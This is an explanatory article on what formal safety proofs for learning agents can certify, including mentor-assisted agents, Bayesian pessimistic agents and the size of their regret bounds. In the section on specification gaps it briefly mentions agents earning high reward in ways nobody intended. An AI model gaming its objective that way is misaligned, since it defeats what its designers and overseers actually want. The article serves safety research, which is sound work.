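# What provable safety guarantees for learning agents can and cannot certify

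## What does a safety proof about a learning agent say?

A provable safety guarantee is a theorem that a learning agent will behave acceptably, in a sense the theorem defines, whenever certain listed assumptions hold. A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour with experience, such as the software that steers a warehouse robot and adjusts its routes after each trip. Tests show how such a program behaved in the situations its makers tried, while a theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. This makes theorems attractive wherever a single mistake could injure someone or do lasting damage.

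Most guarantees for learning agents come from learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how well and how quickly programs can learn. Formal verification is a separate field, in which engineers prove that a program or hardware design meets a formal statement of its purpose, usually with a computer checking each step. Results in both fields show that if certain assumptions hold, then a property holds, perhaps with some stated probability. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved such a result for an agent that can ask a human supervisor questions. Their summary for lay readers says only that the algorithm avoids catastrophe "under some mild conditions", but the theorem states those conditions in full. If one of them fails in the real world, the theorem is still true, but it no longer gives any information about how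 the agent will behave.

### Agents, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for programs that make one decision after another. In the standard picture, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent interacts with an external environment. The agent picks an action, receives an observation from the environment, and updates its internal state before picking again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and its goal is to collect as much total reward as it can.

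Many theorems describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. For the warehouse robot, the states might be its positions on the floor, plus one for lying wrecked at the bottom of the stairs. The learner usually knows which states and actions exist but has to discover the rewards and probabilities. The framework also assumes that the agent can fully observe its state, which Murphy presents as a simplification of a harder problem.

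The usual measure of success is regret, which is a reference policy's expected total reward over T steps minus the total the agent earns. The reference is often the best possible policy, which an agent could follow only if it knew the whole MDP from the start. It can also be a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows the agent what to do when asked. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) measures regret against a mentor who need not be perfect.

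With these terms a complete guarantee fits in a few lines. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an algorithm called UCRL2 in an MDP with S states and A actions. They define the diameter D as the average number of steps that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, taken for the worst pair of states. If D is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

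34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The assumption is that the environment has a finite diameter, and the property is the limit on regret. The user chooses δ, and with δ = 0.05 the bound may fail in up to one run in twenty. That allowance covers bad luck in the rewards and transitions, but not the chance that the real environment has no finite diameter. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the general point that a learning algorithm works for a class of MDPs, and that the choice of class amounts to the agent's assumptions about its hidden environment.

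### Low average regret and low total regret

The regret bound for UCRL2 grows roughly with the square root of T, so it is sublinear. This means total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the average regret per step goes to zero. Most of learning theory aims for sublinear regret. Subconstant regret is a much stronger condition that requires total regret itself to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. The table shows the difference using two made-up formulas.

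| Planned steps T | Sublinear: total regret √T | Average per step | Subconstant: total regret 10/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Take an agent that errs on 1,000 of 1,000,000 steps and loses one unit of reward per error. Its average regret is only 0.001. Suppose each error also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a catastrophe, meaning an error that no later good behaviour can repair. The chance of getting through all 1,000 errors without a catastrophe is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the agent is more likely than not to cause one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for subconstant regret, and they define regret as the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. A total regret of 0.01 then means that the agent is one percentage point more likely than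 the mentor to cause a catastrophe at some point in the run.

Regret against an optimal mentor accumulates during a run, but the final total can be smaller for a longer planned run because the designer sets the algorithm's parameters according to the planned length, T. An agent that has to last a million steps runs with stricter settings than one that has to last a hundred. In the table's last column, the allowance per step falls from 0.01 to 0.00000001.

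How much a catastrophe adds to regret also depends on the states in which the reference policy is evaluated. One convention compares the agent and the reference policy in the states the agent has reached. A robot that has wrecked itself by falling down the stairs then has no further regret, because even the best policy could do nothing with a wrecked robot. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the agent run separately from the same start, so an early fall adds almost everything the mentor later earns to the agent's regret. Sublinear regret under this convention rules out a likely early disaster, but not a late one. If each step earns at most one unit, a robot that matches its mentor until it wrecks itself after step 999,000 of a million-step run has a regret of at most 1,000.

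### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot have a guarantee of either kind without further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues show why with a small MDP they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. Marcus Hutter gave an earlier version in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where the first action fixes every later reward at 1 or at 0.

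The argument uses only two possible worlds, which are identical except that action 1 leads to Heaven in one and action 2 does in the other. The agent has seen nothing before its first choice, so its probability of choosing action 1 must be the same in both worlds. In at least one of them, it therefore goes to Hell with probability one half or more. A mentor who knows the way to Heaven beats an agent in Hell by T − 1, so in that world the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, or about 500,000 over a million steps. More computing power or a better learning rule would not help, because the agent finds out which world it is in only after its first action, when it is too late to use that knowledge.

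Always refusing to act doesn't guarantee low regret either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent choosing between a safe option that always earns 0 and a risky option that earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The risky reward is assumed to change by at most L times the distance between two inputs (Lipschitz continuity). Over T steps, every input the agent sees is at distance T from the one input where the risky option is known to be good. On the inputs it sees, the risky option earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − L·T, a huge loss, in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that never takes the risk has expected regret of at least T/2, and an agent that takes it even once has expected regret of at least (L·T − 1)/2. With L = 1 and a million steps, both bounds are about 500,000.

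So every guarantee for such an agent has to rely on an assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the published work into three kinds, according to which assumption it makes.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. Some theorems reset the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others require that every state be reachable from every other, as Jaksch and colleagues do by assuming a finite diameter; the warehouse robot, for example, could always get back up the stairs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such environments "there is no such thing as real danger". Plaut and colleagues also treat judging an agent only from its current state as a form of this assumption, since an agent in Hell counts as a success by that standard. The assumption suits a video game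 or a simulator, which can be restarted after a failure, but for a surgical robot it removes the danger that a safety guarantee should address.

Other theorems assume the agent has prior knowledge. It may know exactly which actions are forbidden, as if the robot had a map with the stairs marked, or it may start with a policy that is already fully safe. Liaw and Plaut's positive result roughly fits this category, since their agent knows that abstaining is always safe and that its existing policy works on familiar inputs. Someone has to acquire that knowledge first, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the knowledge.

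The remaining kind is outside help, usually from a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, argue that an agent cannot guarantee its own safety in fully general environments and so needs some external guidance. Plaut and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume a mentor in high-stakes work, where a doctor or a backup driver is often present anyway. Liaw and Plaut doubt that this can last, because it may be impractical to give each of a growing number of AI systems its own human supervisor. A mentor is also not enough alone, because the agent needs some way to tell when to ask for help. The theorems about mentors provide this through further assumptions, for example that similar states call for similar actions.

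### Six places where a guarantee and a system can part

A correct theorem about an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will work. Verified programs have failed in use even though their proofs were valid. Such failures can arise in six places.

1. *The specification* is the formal statement of what the system is supposed to do or avoid, and it may leave out something that people wanted. Ebtekar and Cohen remark that a designer's intended objective "resists precise specification", which is why an agent can earn high reward in ways that nobody intended. Regret bounds have a simple version of this gap, because "nearly as safe as the mentor" does not mean "safe". Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe in the long run.

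2. *The model of the system and its surroundings* fixes what the mathematics can describe at all. If the states of an MDP are the robot's positions, the model has no place for a wet floor. Where there are attackers, the model includes a threat model, the formal description of what an attacker can see and do. Some mismatches do little harm. Cohen and colleagues note that algorithms built for bell-curve noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, whereas algorithms built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in one that has them.

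3. *The stated assumptions* are the conditions in the theorem's own text. They are easier to examine than the model, because a reader can take them one at a time and compare them with the system. The comparison may still go badly. The agent of Plaut and colleagues must measure perfectly how far each new state lies from the states it has already asked about. They liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and call such a detector a major open problem.

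4. *The trusted base* is everything that a proof takes for granted without proving it, such as the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. Theorems about learning usually concern an algorithm on paper, and the deployed agent is software. Plaut and colleagues have their agent consult the mentor at random moments as well as in unfamiliar states, and one step of the proof needs those moments to be independent of the agent's actions. In a real system they would come from a random number generator. A faulty generator could void the guarantee even if every line of the proof were right.

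5. *The proof or its checker* may be wrong. A mathematician can overlook a case, and a program that checks proofs can have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement. The checker is strictly a part of the trusted base, but it deserves a separate entry. A faulty compiler leaves the theorem true and breaks only its link to the running program, while a faulty checker may mean that there was never a theorem.

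6. *The size of the bound* decides whether a true guarantee is of any use. Take the formula for UCRL2 with 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10, a million steps and δ = 0.05. It limits regret to about 19.7 million. Rewards in that setting lie between 0 and 1, so no agent could lose more than 1 million however badly it behaved. With the same numbers and a longer run, the bound drops below the worst possible loss only after about 534 million steps.

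## What has been proved about agents that can ask a mentor for help?

The bound for UCRL2 applies only where the agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues replaced that condition with a mentor in two papers. The first, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, deals only with the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The second, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, covers an agent that must also earn reward in an MDP.

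In the conference paper, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows the action that the mentor's policy prescribes for that input. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

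Plaut and colleagues measure regret in two ways. Multiplicative regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's. This is stricter than the difference between the two probabilities. If multiplicative regret is 0.01, the agent is about 99% as likely as the mentor to survive. Additive regret is the sum, over all steps, of the mentor's payoff minus the agent's. If the agent is no safer than the mentor at any step, its survival probability falls short of the mentor's by at most the additive regret. For both measures, the aim is subconstant regret with a sublinear number of questions, so that the agent gradually stops needing the mentor.

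### A mentor and smooth payoffs are not enough

The conference paper begins with a negative theorem. Take any agent whose number of questions is sublinear in T. Plaut and colleagues proved that if nothing restricts the mentor's policy, the agent's worst-case regret grows without limit as T grows, at least in proportion to

L · √(T / (Q + 1)).

Here Q is the largest expected number of questions, and L limits how fast payoffs may change from one input to the next. In the worst case, the agent's chance of surviving the run goes to zero even with a perfect mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

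The proof uses a simple environment with two actions, where each input is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. That interval is divided into many equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe in each one. The other action is perfectly safe only at the section's edges and becomes steadily riskier towards the middle, with slope L. The mentor's answer reveals the safe action for one section and nothing about the others. In sections where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

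If there are too few sections, the agent could learn everything by asking once in each. With as many sections as steps, risk cannot build up within a section, and the total damage stays constant however long the run is. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a number in between, the square root of Q times T.

Suppose L = 1 and an agent asks 10,000 times in a million steps. There are 100,000 sections, and at least 90,000 of them contain no question. The agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 2.5 in a million. By this estimate, it has about a 32% chance of getting through the run. If it runs for ten billion steps and asks a million times, the chance falls to about 4 in a million. The formal proof uses more cautious constants, so it needs longer runs to reach such figures, but the limit is the same.

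With 100,000 sections, the mentor's policy could be any of 2^100,000 patterns, so the agent can infer almost nothing about the remaining sections from what the mentor has already told it. This is true even though the inputs are random, the payoffs never change, and nearby inputs have similar payoffs. A positive result therefore requires a limit on what the mentor's policy may look like. It also requires nearby inputs to have similar payoffs, since Plaut and colleagues also show that avoiding catastrophe is impossible, even with a simple policy class, if similar inputs may call for unrelated actions.

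### The assumptions behind the positive results

Local generalization is the assumption that lets the agent carry an answer over from one input to another. In symbols,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a for input x, m(x) is the mentor's action for x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs, each written as a list of n numbers. The formula compares two actions for the same input x: the one the mentor would take there, and one borrowed from x′. With L = 1, borrowing an answer from an input at distance 0.01 costs at most one percentage point of safety. If the mentor always acts optimally, ordinary Lipschitz continuity of the payoffs is enough to guarantee this.

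Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading X-rays. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption may fail for an encoding that records only size, and restoring it would require an encoding that puts the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it must know the exact distance from the present input to the nearest of certain earlier inputs, and it must observe its state fully.

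The agent also knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's (realizability), though not which member of the class it is. The class has to be simple in one of two senses, both standard in learning theory:

- *Finite Littlestone dimension.* This is the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force on the best deterministic learner, when the learner hears the right answer after every guess and some policy in the class is always right.
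- *Finite VC dimension with sigma-smooth inputs.* The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Inputs are sigma-smooth if no set of inputs ever gets more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one.

The second option exists because some very simple classes have infinite Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of policies "drive on if the gap is wider than c", with one policy for each cutoff c. Its VC dimension is 1, since no cutoff makes the robot stop at a wide gap and drive on at a narrow one. Yet an adversary can keep choosing a gap between the widest one where the robot had to stop and the narrowest one where it could drive, and declare every guess wrong. Sigma-smoothness stops the adversary from choosing gaps this precisely. With σ = 0.1, a range that holds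 1% of all gaps under the reference distribution can receive at most 10% of the probability at any step.

For an MDP, the smoothness conditions apply to the transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a state at distance r, the probability of landing in any set of states can change by at most L·r. Sigma-smoothness also means that an action cannot lead to one exact state with certainty unless the reference distribution gives that state a probability of at least σ. This is a real restriction for a robot whose last move exactly determines its next position.

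The mentor follows one fixed policy throughout and may be imperfect. However, the multiplicative bound on the agent's regret contains the factor 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is a lower limit on the payoffs, so the bound is weaker if an action can be nearly certain to end in disaster. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that an application should perhaps not go ahead if no such mentor exists. This standard is demanding over long runs, because a mentor needs a risk per step well below one in a million to have a good chance of avoiding disaster over a million steps.

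### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Before the run, the agent replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy equal weight. In Plaut and colleagues' version for two actions, each step goes as follows.

1. The agent draws a default action at random. The probability of each action is the share of the total weight held by the policies that recommend it.
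2. The agent goes through the earlier states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, and picks out those where the mentor took the same action as the present default. It measures the distance to the nearest of them.
3. If that distance is at most a threshold ε, the agent takes the default action.
4. If the distance is larger, or no such state exists, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
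5. With a small fixed probability, whether or not the state was familiar, the agent also uses the mentor's answer to learn. It multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by about 0.37 and rescales the weights.

Suppose ε corresponds to 0.2 mm in the X-ray example, and the agent has stored a 3 mm spot that the mentor ignored. If the default for a 3.1 mm spot is "ignore", the agent ignores it. If the default for a 6 mm spot is also "ignore", the agent asks, because the closest stored case that supports ignoring it differs by 3 mm. The mentor orders a biopsy. If a 5.9 mm spot comes next and the default is still "ignore", the agent asks again. The stored 6 mm case is close, but the mentor ordered a biopsy for it, so it gives no evidence that ignoring the new spot is safe.

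This rule limits how much each mistake can lower the payoff. When the agent follows a default in a familiar state, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within distance ε. The mentor might now act differently, but by local generalization the default lowers the payoff by at most L·ε. The learning method limits the number of such mistakes, and the total additive regret is at most the number of mistakes times L·ε.

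The number of questions is harder to limit. The agent may ask in two states less than ε apart, as with the 6 mm and 5.9 mm spots, so it isn't enough to count how many points more than ε apart fit into a bounded space. Plaut and colleagues therefore split the questions into two groups. If the default was wrong, the question counts among the learner's mistakes, which the proof has already limited. If the default was right, any other such state with the same mentor action is more than ε away. The number of these states is at most of order (W/ε)ⁿ for each action, where n is the number of dimensions and W is the largest distance between two states the agent visits. The questions the agent asks at random in order to learn add to this total. A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful, but halving ε multiplies the limit on the second group by 2ⁿ.

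### From counting mistakes to earning reward

The conference paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, using a chain of three reductions, each of which turns any solution of one problem into a solution of a harder one.

The chain of reductions starts from the classic setting, in which the learner sees the right answer after every step and catastrophe is impossible. In the first reduction, the agent asks for help with probability k/T at each step and trains the learner only on the steps where it asks. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes over k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k)·R(k) on average over T steps. For example, if R(k) is 10 and the agent asks on one step in ten, it makes at most 100 mistakes on average.

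If some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor (an assumption called realizability), the number of mistakes grows only with log T or is bounded by the Littlestone dimension. Without this assumption, typical regret bounds in the classic setting are of order √T, which is too large for the rest of the argument.

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. It multiplies the limit on the number of mistakes by L·ε to get a limit on catastrophe regret.

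The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any agent with additive catastrophe regret of at most R has MDP regret of at most (T + 1)·R. The proof splits the MDP regret into two parts, using the reward that the mentor's actions would get in the states the agent reaches.

- *Action-based regret* is the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there. It has the same form as additive catastrophe regret, with rewards in place of survival probabilities, so it is at most R.
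- *State-based regret* is what the mentor earns in the mentor's own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the places are where the agent ends up.

The second quantity brings in the factor T. Each time the agent acts differently from the mentor, it slightly shifts the probabilities of the next state. The guarantee limits the sum of those shifts over the whole run to R, so at any step the mentor's probability of being in some set of good states exceeds the agent's by at most R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states reduces the agent's reward by at most R per step, and by at most T·R in total. Adding the action-based part gives (T + 1)·R.

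This argument works because the agent never sees payoffs or rewards. Its behaviour therefore does not depend on them, and the catastrophe guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This lets the proof replace payoffs with rewards or with the probabilities of reaching certain states. A variant of the argument drops the requirement that rewards be smooth, and the final theorem needs smoothness only for the transitions.

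With R = 0.001 and a million steps, the MDP regret is at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per step on average. The factor T reflects the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one wrong action can lose the agent up to one unit of reward on every later step. Because of this factor, the middle of the chain must give subconstant regret. If R were only sublinear in T, growing like √T for example, the bound T·R would exceed the most the agent could lose.

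### The final bounds in numbers

For T steps, n dimensions and a policy class of dimension d, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and the expected number of random questions to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Up to constant factors, this gives:

- additive catastrophe regret of at most L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ);
- MDP regret of at most L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ);
- an expected number of questions of at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Wⁿ), where the bound uses the average value of Wⁿ.

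If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the terms in σ disappear. These bounds are for two actions. With more than two, the agent can run one copy of the method for each action to predict whether the mentor would choose it, and the bounds add up across the copies.

The exponents follow from the steps above. Leaving out d, σ and logarithms, the number of mistakes is T/k, or T^(1/(2n+2)). The agent loses at most L·ε per mistake, and ε is T^(−2/(2n+2)), so its total loss is at most L·T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. Multiplying this by T gives the MDP bound, which is sublinear.

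How fast it goes to zero depends on n. The table sets every constant to one, along with the bracketed factor in the bound on questions, so the results only illustrate the rates. They are also upper bounds, so a real agent might ask fewer questions.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, T = 1,000,000 | Steps needed for a 1% share | Threshold ε, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 | 0.001 |
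| 2 | 10% | 10^12 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 | 0.87 |

An agent that had made a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26 by now. By this formula, at ten dimensions it would still be asking on about 6% of steps. Ten numbers are very few for describing an operating theatre or a street. The factor Wⁿ can also increase the bound. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √10, so Wⁿ can reach 100,000, and the bound on questions then exceeds the number of steps.

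The last column of the table shows the effect on safety. At ten dimensions and a million steps, the agent treats a state as familiar if it lies within 0.28 of a suitable earlier one. With L = 1, a single mistake in a familiar state may carry a 28% risk of catastrophe. The regret bound adds up these risks. With L = 1, d = 10, n = 10 and the sigma term dropped, the bound on additive catastrophe regret at a million steps is about 74. Two survival probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 74 gives no information about whether the agent survives. By the same formula, the bound falls below 1 only after roughly 10^71 steps and reaches 0.01 after about 10^120.

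Even in one dimension, the bound is about 4.4 at a million steps and drops below 1 only after about two billion. The MDP bound is about T times larger, so it is uninformative over the same range. At ten dimensions and a million steps, the MDP bound is about 74 million units of reward, but the agent can lose at most one million.

On their conference slides, Plaut and colleagues summarize their main result by saying that if a policy class is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with it, given a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar inputs. This holds in the limit, but it does not mean that learning is equally fast. In the classic setting, the number of mistakes depends on d and log T, not on n. The dependence on n arises because the mentor's answers have to cover the state space.

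Irreversibility may not be the cause of that dependence. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), in 2012 for MDPs with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. Maillard and colleagues and Kosoy proved the two earlier regret guarantees on reward that use outside help in irreversible MDPs. Both avoid the exponential dependence by assuming finitely many states, but their bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so they don't help when the agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

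The journal paper also changed the rates for avoiding catastrophe. In the conference version, Plaut and colleagues bounded queries by order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and catastrophe regret by order T^(−1/(2n+1)). At ten dimensions and a million steps, the share of steps with a question is 72% under the older bound and 53% under the newer one. In exchange, the exponent for catastrophe regret became slightly worse, which raises the corresponding factor from 0.52 to 0.53. The larger gain is in the regret bound's other factors, because the newer bound adds d · log T and 1/σ instead of multiplying them. With d = 10, σ = 0.1 and a million steps, this reduces a factor of about 1,380 to about 150.

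### What remains open

Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm "is not ready for practical usage", partly because of the computation it requires. The concrete version would have to weigh every policy in a finite list whenever it acts, and that list can be very large. The standard upper bound on its size at accuracy 1/T is (41·T)^d, which is about 10^76 policies for d = 10 and a million steps. Some methods for ordinary online learning avoid writing out such a list, and Plaut and colleagues suggest adapting them.

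They also acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. This is partly because their agent starts with no data and learns only by asking. They expect examples recorded before deployment to improve the bounds significantly, since the agent might not have to cover the whole space with questions, but they have not proved how much. The papers also do not show that an agent needs this many questions when the policy class is simple, so a better algorithm may exist.

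The results also assume exact distances, full observation and a known policy class. These are strong requirements, and the authors name each as something to relax. The conference paper leaves open whether finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs are fully adversarial. The model also leaves out learning from near misses, because the agent learns only from a mentor's answers. The journal paper's example of such learning is a person who becomes more careful with food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning.

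Follow-up work published in 2026 has not improved the rates. Liaw and Plaut, whose agent abstains instead of asking, prove sublinear regret when the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Their agent takes risks only within a trusted region around familiar inputs. They show that this caution is necessary, because an agent that always takes the risk on its first step can have infinite expected regret from that step alone if the average distance of inputs from the familiar point is infinite. Their bound still grows exponentially with the dimension, and they describe it as most meaningful when the dimension is low. The result does not carry over to agents with a mentor because the setting is different.

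*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) deals with the same broad class of MDPs as the journal paper, in which an agent may settle in a region it can never leave. It presents methods for learning an optimal policy without a mentor, but they assume finitely many states and an agent that knows the transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to. The agent can use this graph to work out which regions are safe to explore before it enters them. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't have the graph, so it has to ask a mentor.

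## What has been proved about agents that weigh many possible worlds?

Plaut and colleagues' agent has to measure distances between states, and its bounds weaken quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Bayesian agents need neither distances nor smoothness. A Bayesian agent starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the world and gives each one a prior weight, which is its initial probability that the model is true. After every observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The results are called posterior weights. For example, if a warehouse robot gives two models a weight of 0.5 each, then sees something that had a probability of 0.8 under one model and 0.2 under the other, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

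The guarantees for such agents depend on realizability, meaning that the true world must be among those the agent considers. In most of the theorems, the strength of the guarantee also depends on the true world's prior weight. A common choice is to represent each possible world as a computer program and give it a prior weight of about 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that simpler worlds start with more weight.

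### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a Bayesian agent for environments where the next observation may depend on the whole history. At each step, the agent selects models, from most to least probable, until their combined posterior weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

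For example, a robot might have four models with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, where only the model with weight 0.08 has a stairwell behind a certain door. With β = 0.85, the robot keeps the two heaviest models and may go through the door. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the model with the stairwell. In that model, going through the door would end all reward, so the robot stays out.

An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it can also defer to a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their current weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

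The safety theorem is about unprecedented events. An event here can be anything that an action brings about, as long as a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognize it from the history. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent will never be the one to make the event happen for the first time. Here w is the prior weight of the true world and c is a constant that depends on the event. If the mentor never causes the event either, then with at least this probability it never happens.

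The theorem applies to harmless and useful events as well as catastrophes, because the agent has no definition of harm. A sufficiently pessimistic robot, for example, would probably leave every new shortcut to the mentor. Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer limits how often the agent may repeat it.

### Where the prior weight comes in

The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world that behaves exactly like the original until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. If the copy is among the models the agent has kept, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers. The constant c is the copy's prior weight divided by the true world's. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so nothing the agent observes before then changes the ratio of their weights.

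The agent can therefore drop the copy only if the true world's weight falls to (1 − β)/c. Misleading observations can lower that weight, but the chance that it ever falls to a fraction f of its prior value is at most f. Here the prior value is w and the fraction is (1 − β)/(c · w), so the chance that the agent ever drops the copy is at most (1 − β)/(c · w).

Suppose the acceptable risk is 1% and c is 0.1. If w is 0.5, then 1 − β can be at most 0.0005, so the agent has to plan for the worst case among models that hold 99.95% of the weight. If w is 2^(−100), then 1 − β can be at most about 8 × 10^(−34). The program-length prior gives that weight to a world that a 100-bit program can simulate, and 100 bits is about twelve characters of text. For a world that takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β can be at most about 10^(−304).

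With such settings the agent must consider almost every disaster that a short program can describe, so it may defer to its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, but these results hold only in the limit and don't include a rate of convergence.

They call the factor w "less of a bother than it appears" because the mentor could choose the first N actions, and the agent could then use its posterior weights as a new prior. If each observation is twice as probable in the true world as in a rival, 100 observations are enough to turn odds of 1 to 2^100 into even odds. However, this lowers the relative weight only of rivals that predict something different about what the mentor does. A careful mentor never shows the robot what lies behind the dangerous doors, so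 worlds that differ only there keep their relative weights however long the mentor works. The constant c doesn't improve either, since the copy and the true world give the same predictions until the event happens.

Ebtekar and Cohen found a safety bound that does not depend on the complexity of the true world. Their "Golden Handcuffs" agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, while real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the part of the agent that maximizes reward never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it.

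They also proved that the agent's regret against its best mentor is sublinear, of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any small ε. The true world still needs a positive weight w, but the bound depends on w only through the logarithm of 1/w, which is about 69 when w is 2^(−100). Its other factors are large. With L = 10, a single mentor and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound on the sum of squared shortfalls drops below the worst possible total only after about 75 trillion steps. The Golden Handcuffs agent is also an idealization, because no computer can weigh every possible program.

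### A finite list of worlds

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved rates for an agent with a finite list of N possible worlds. Each world specifies a finite MDP and how an advisor would behave in it. Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it never takes an action that permanently lowers the attainable reward and, in every state, has a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. A sane advisor may therefore perform quite badly, as long as it avoids traps.

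The agent starts with equal weights on all N worlds, draws one at random according to the current weights, and follows the best policy for that world for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks all the worlds it has not ruled out. If the advisor would sometimes take the action in all of them, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If there is a remaining world in which the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent also rules out any world whose weight falls below a threshold. This threshold must be far below 1/N, or the agent could too easily rule out the true world.

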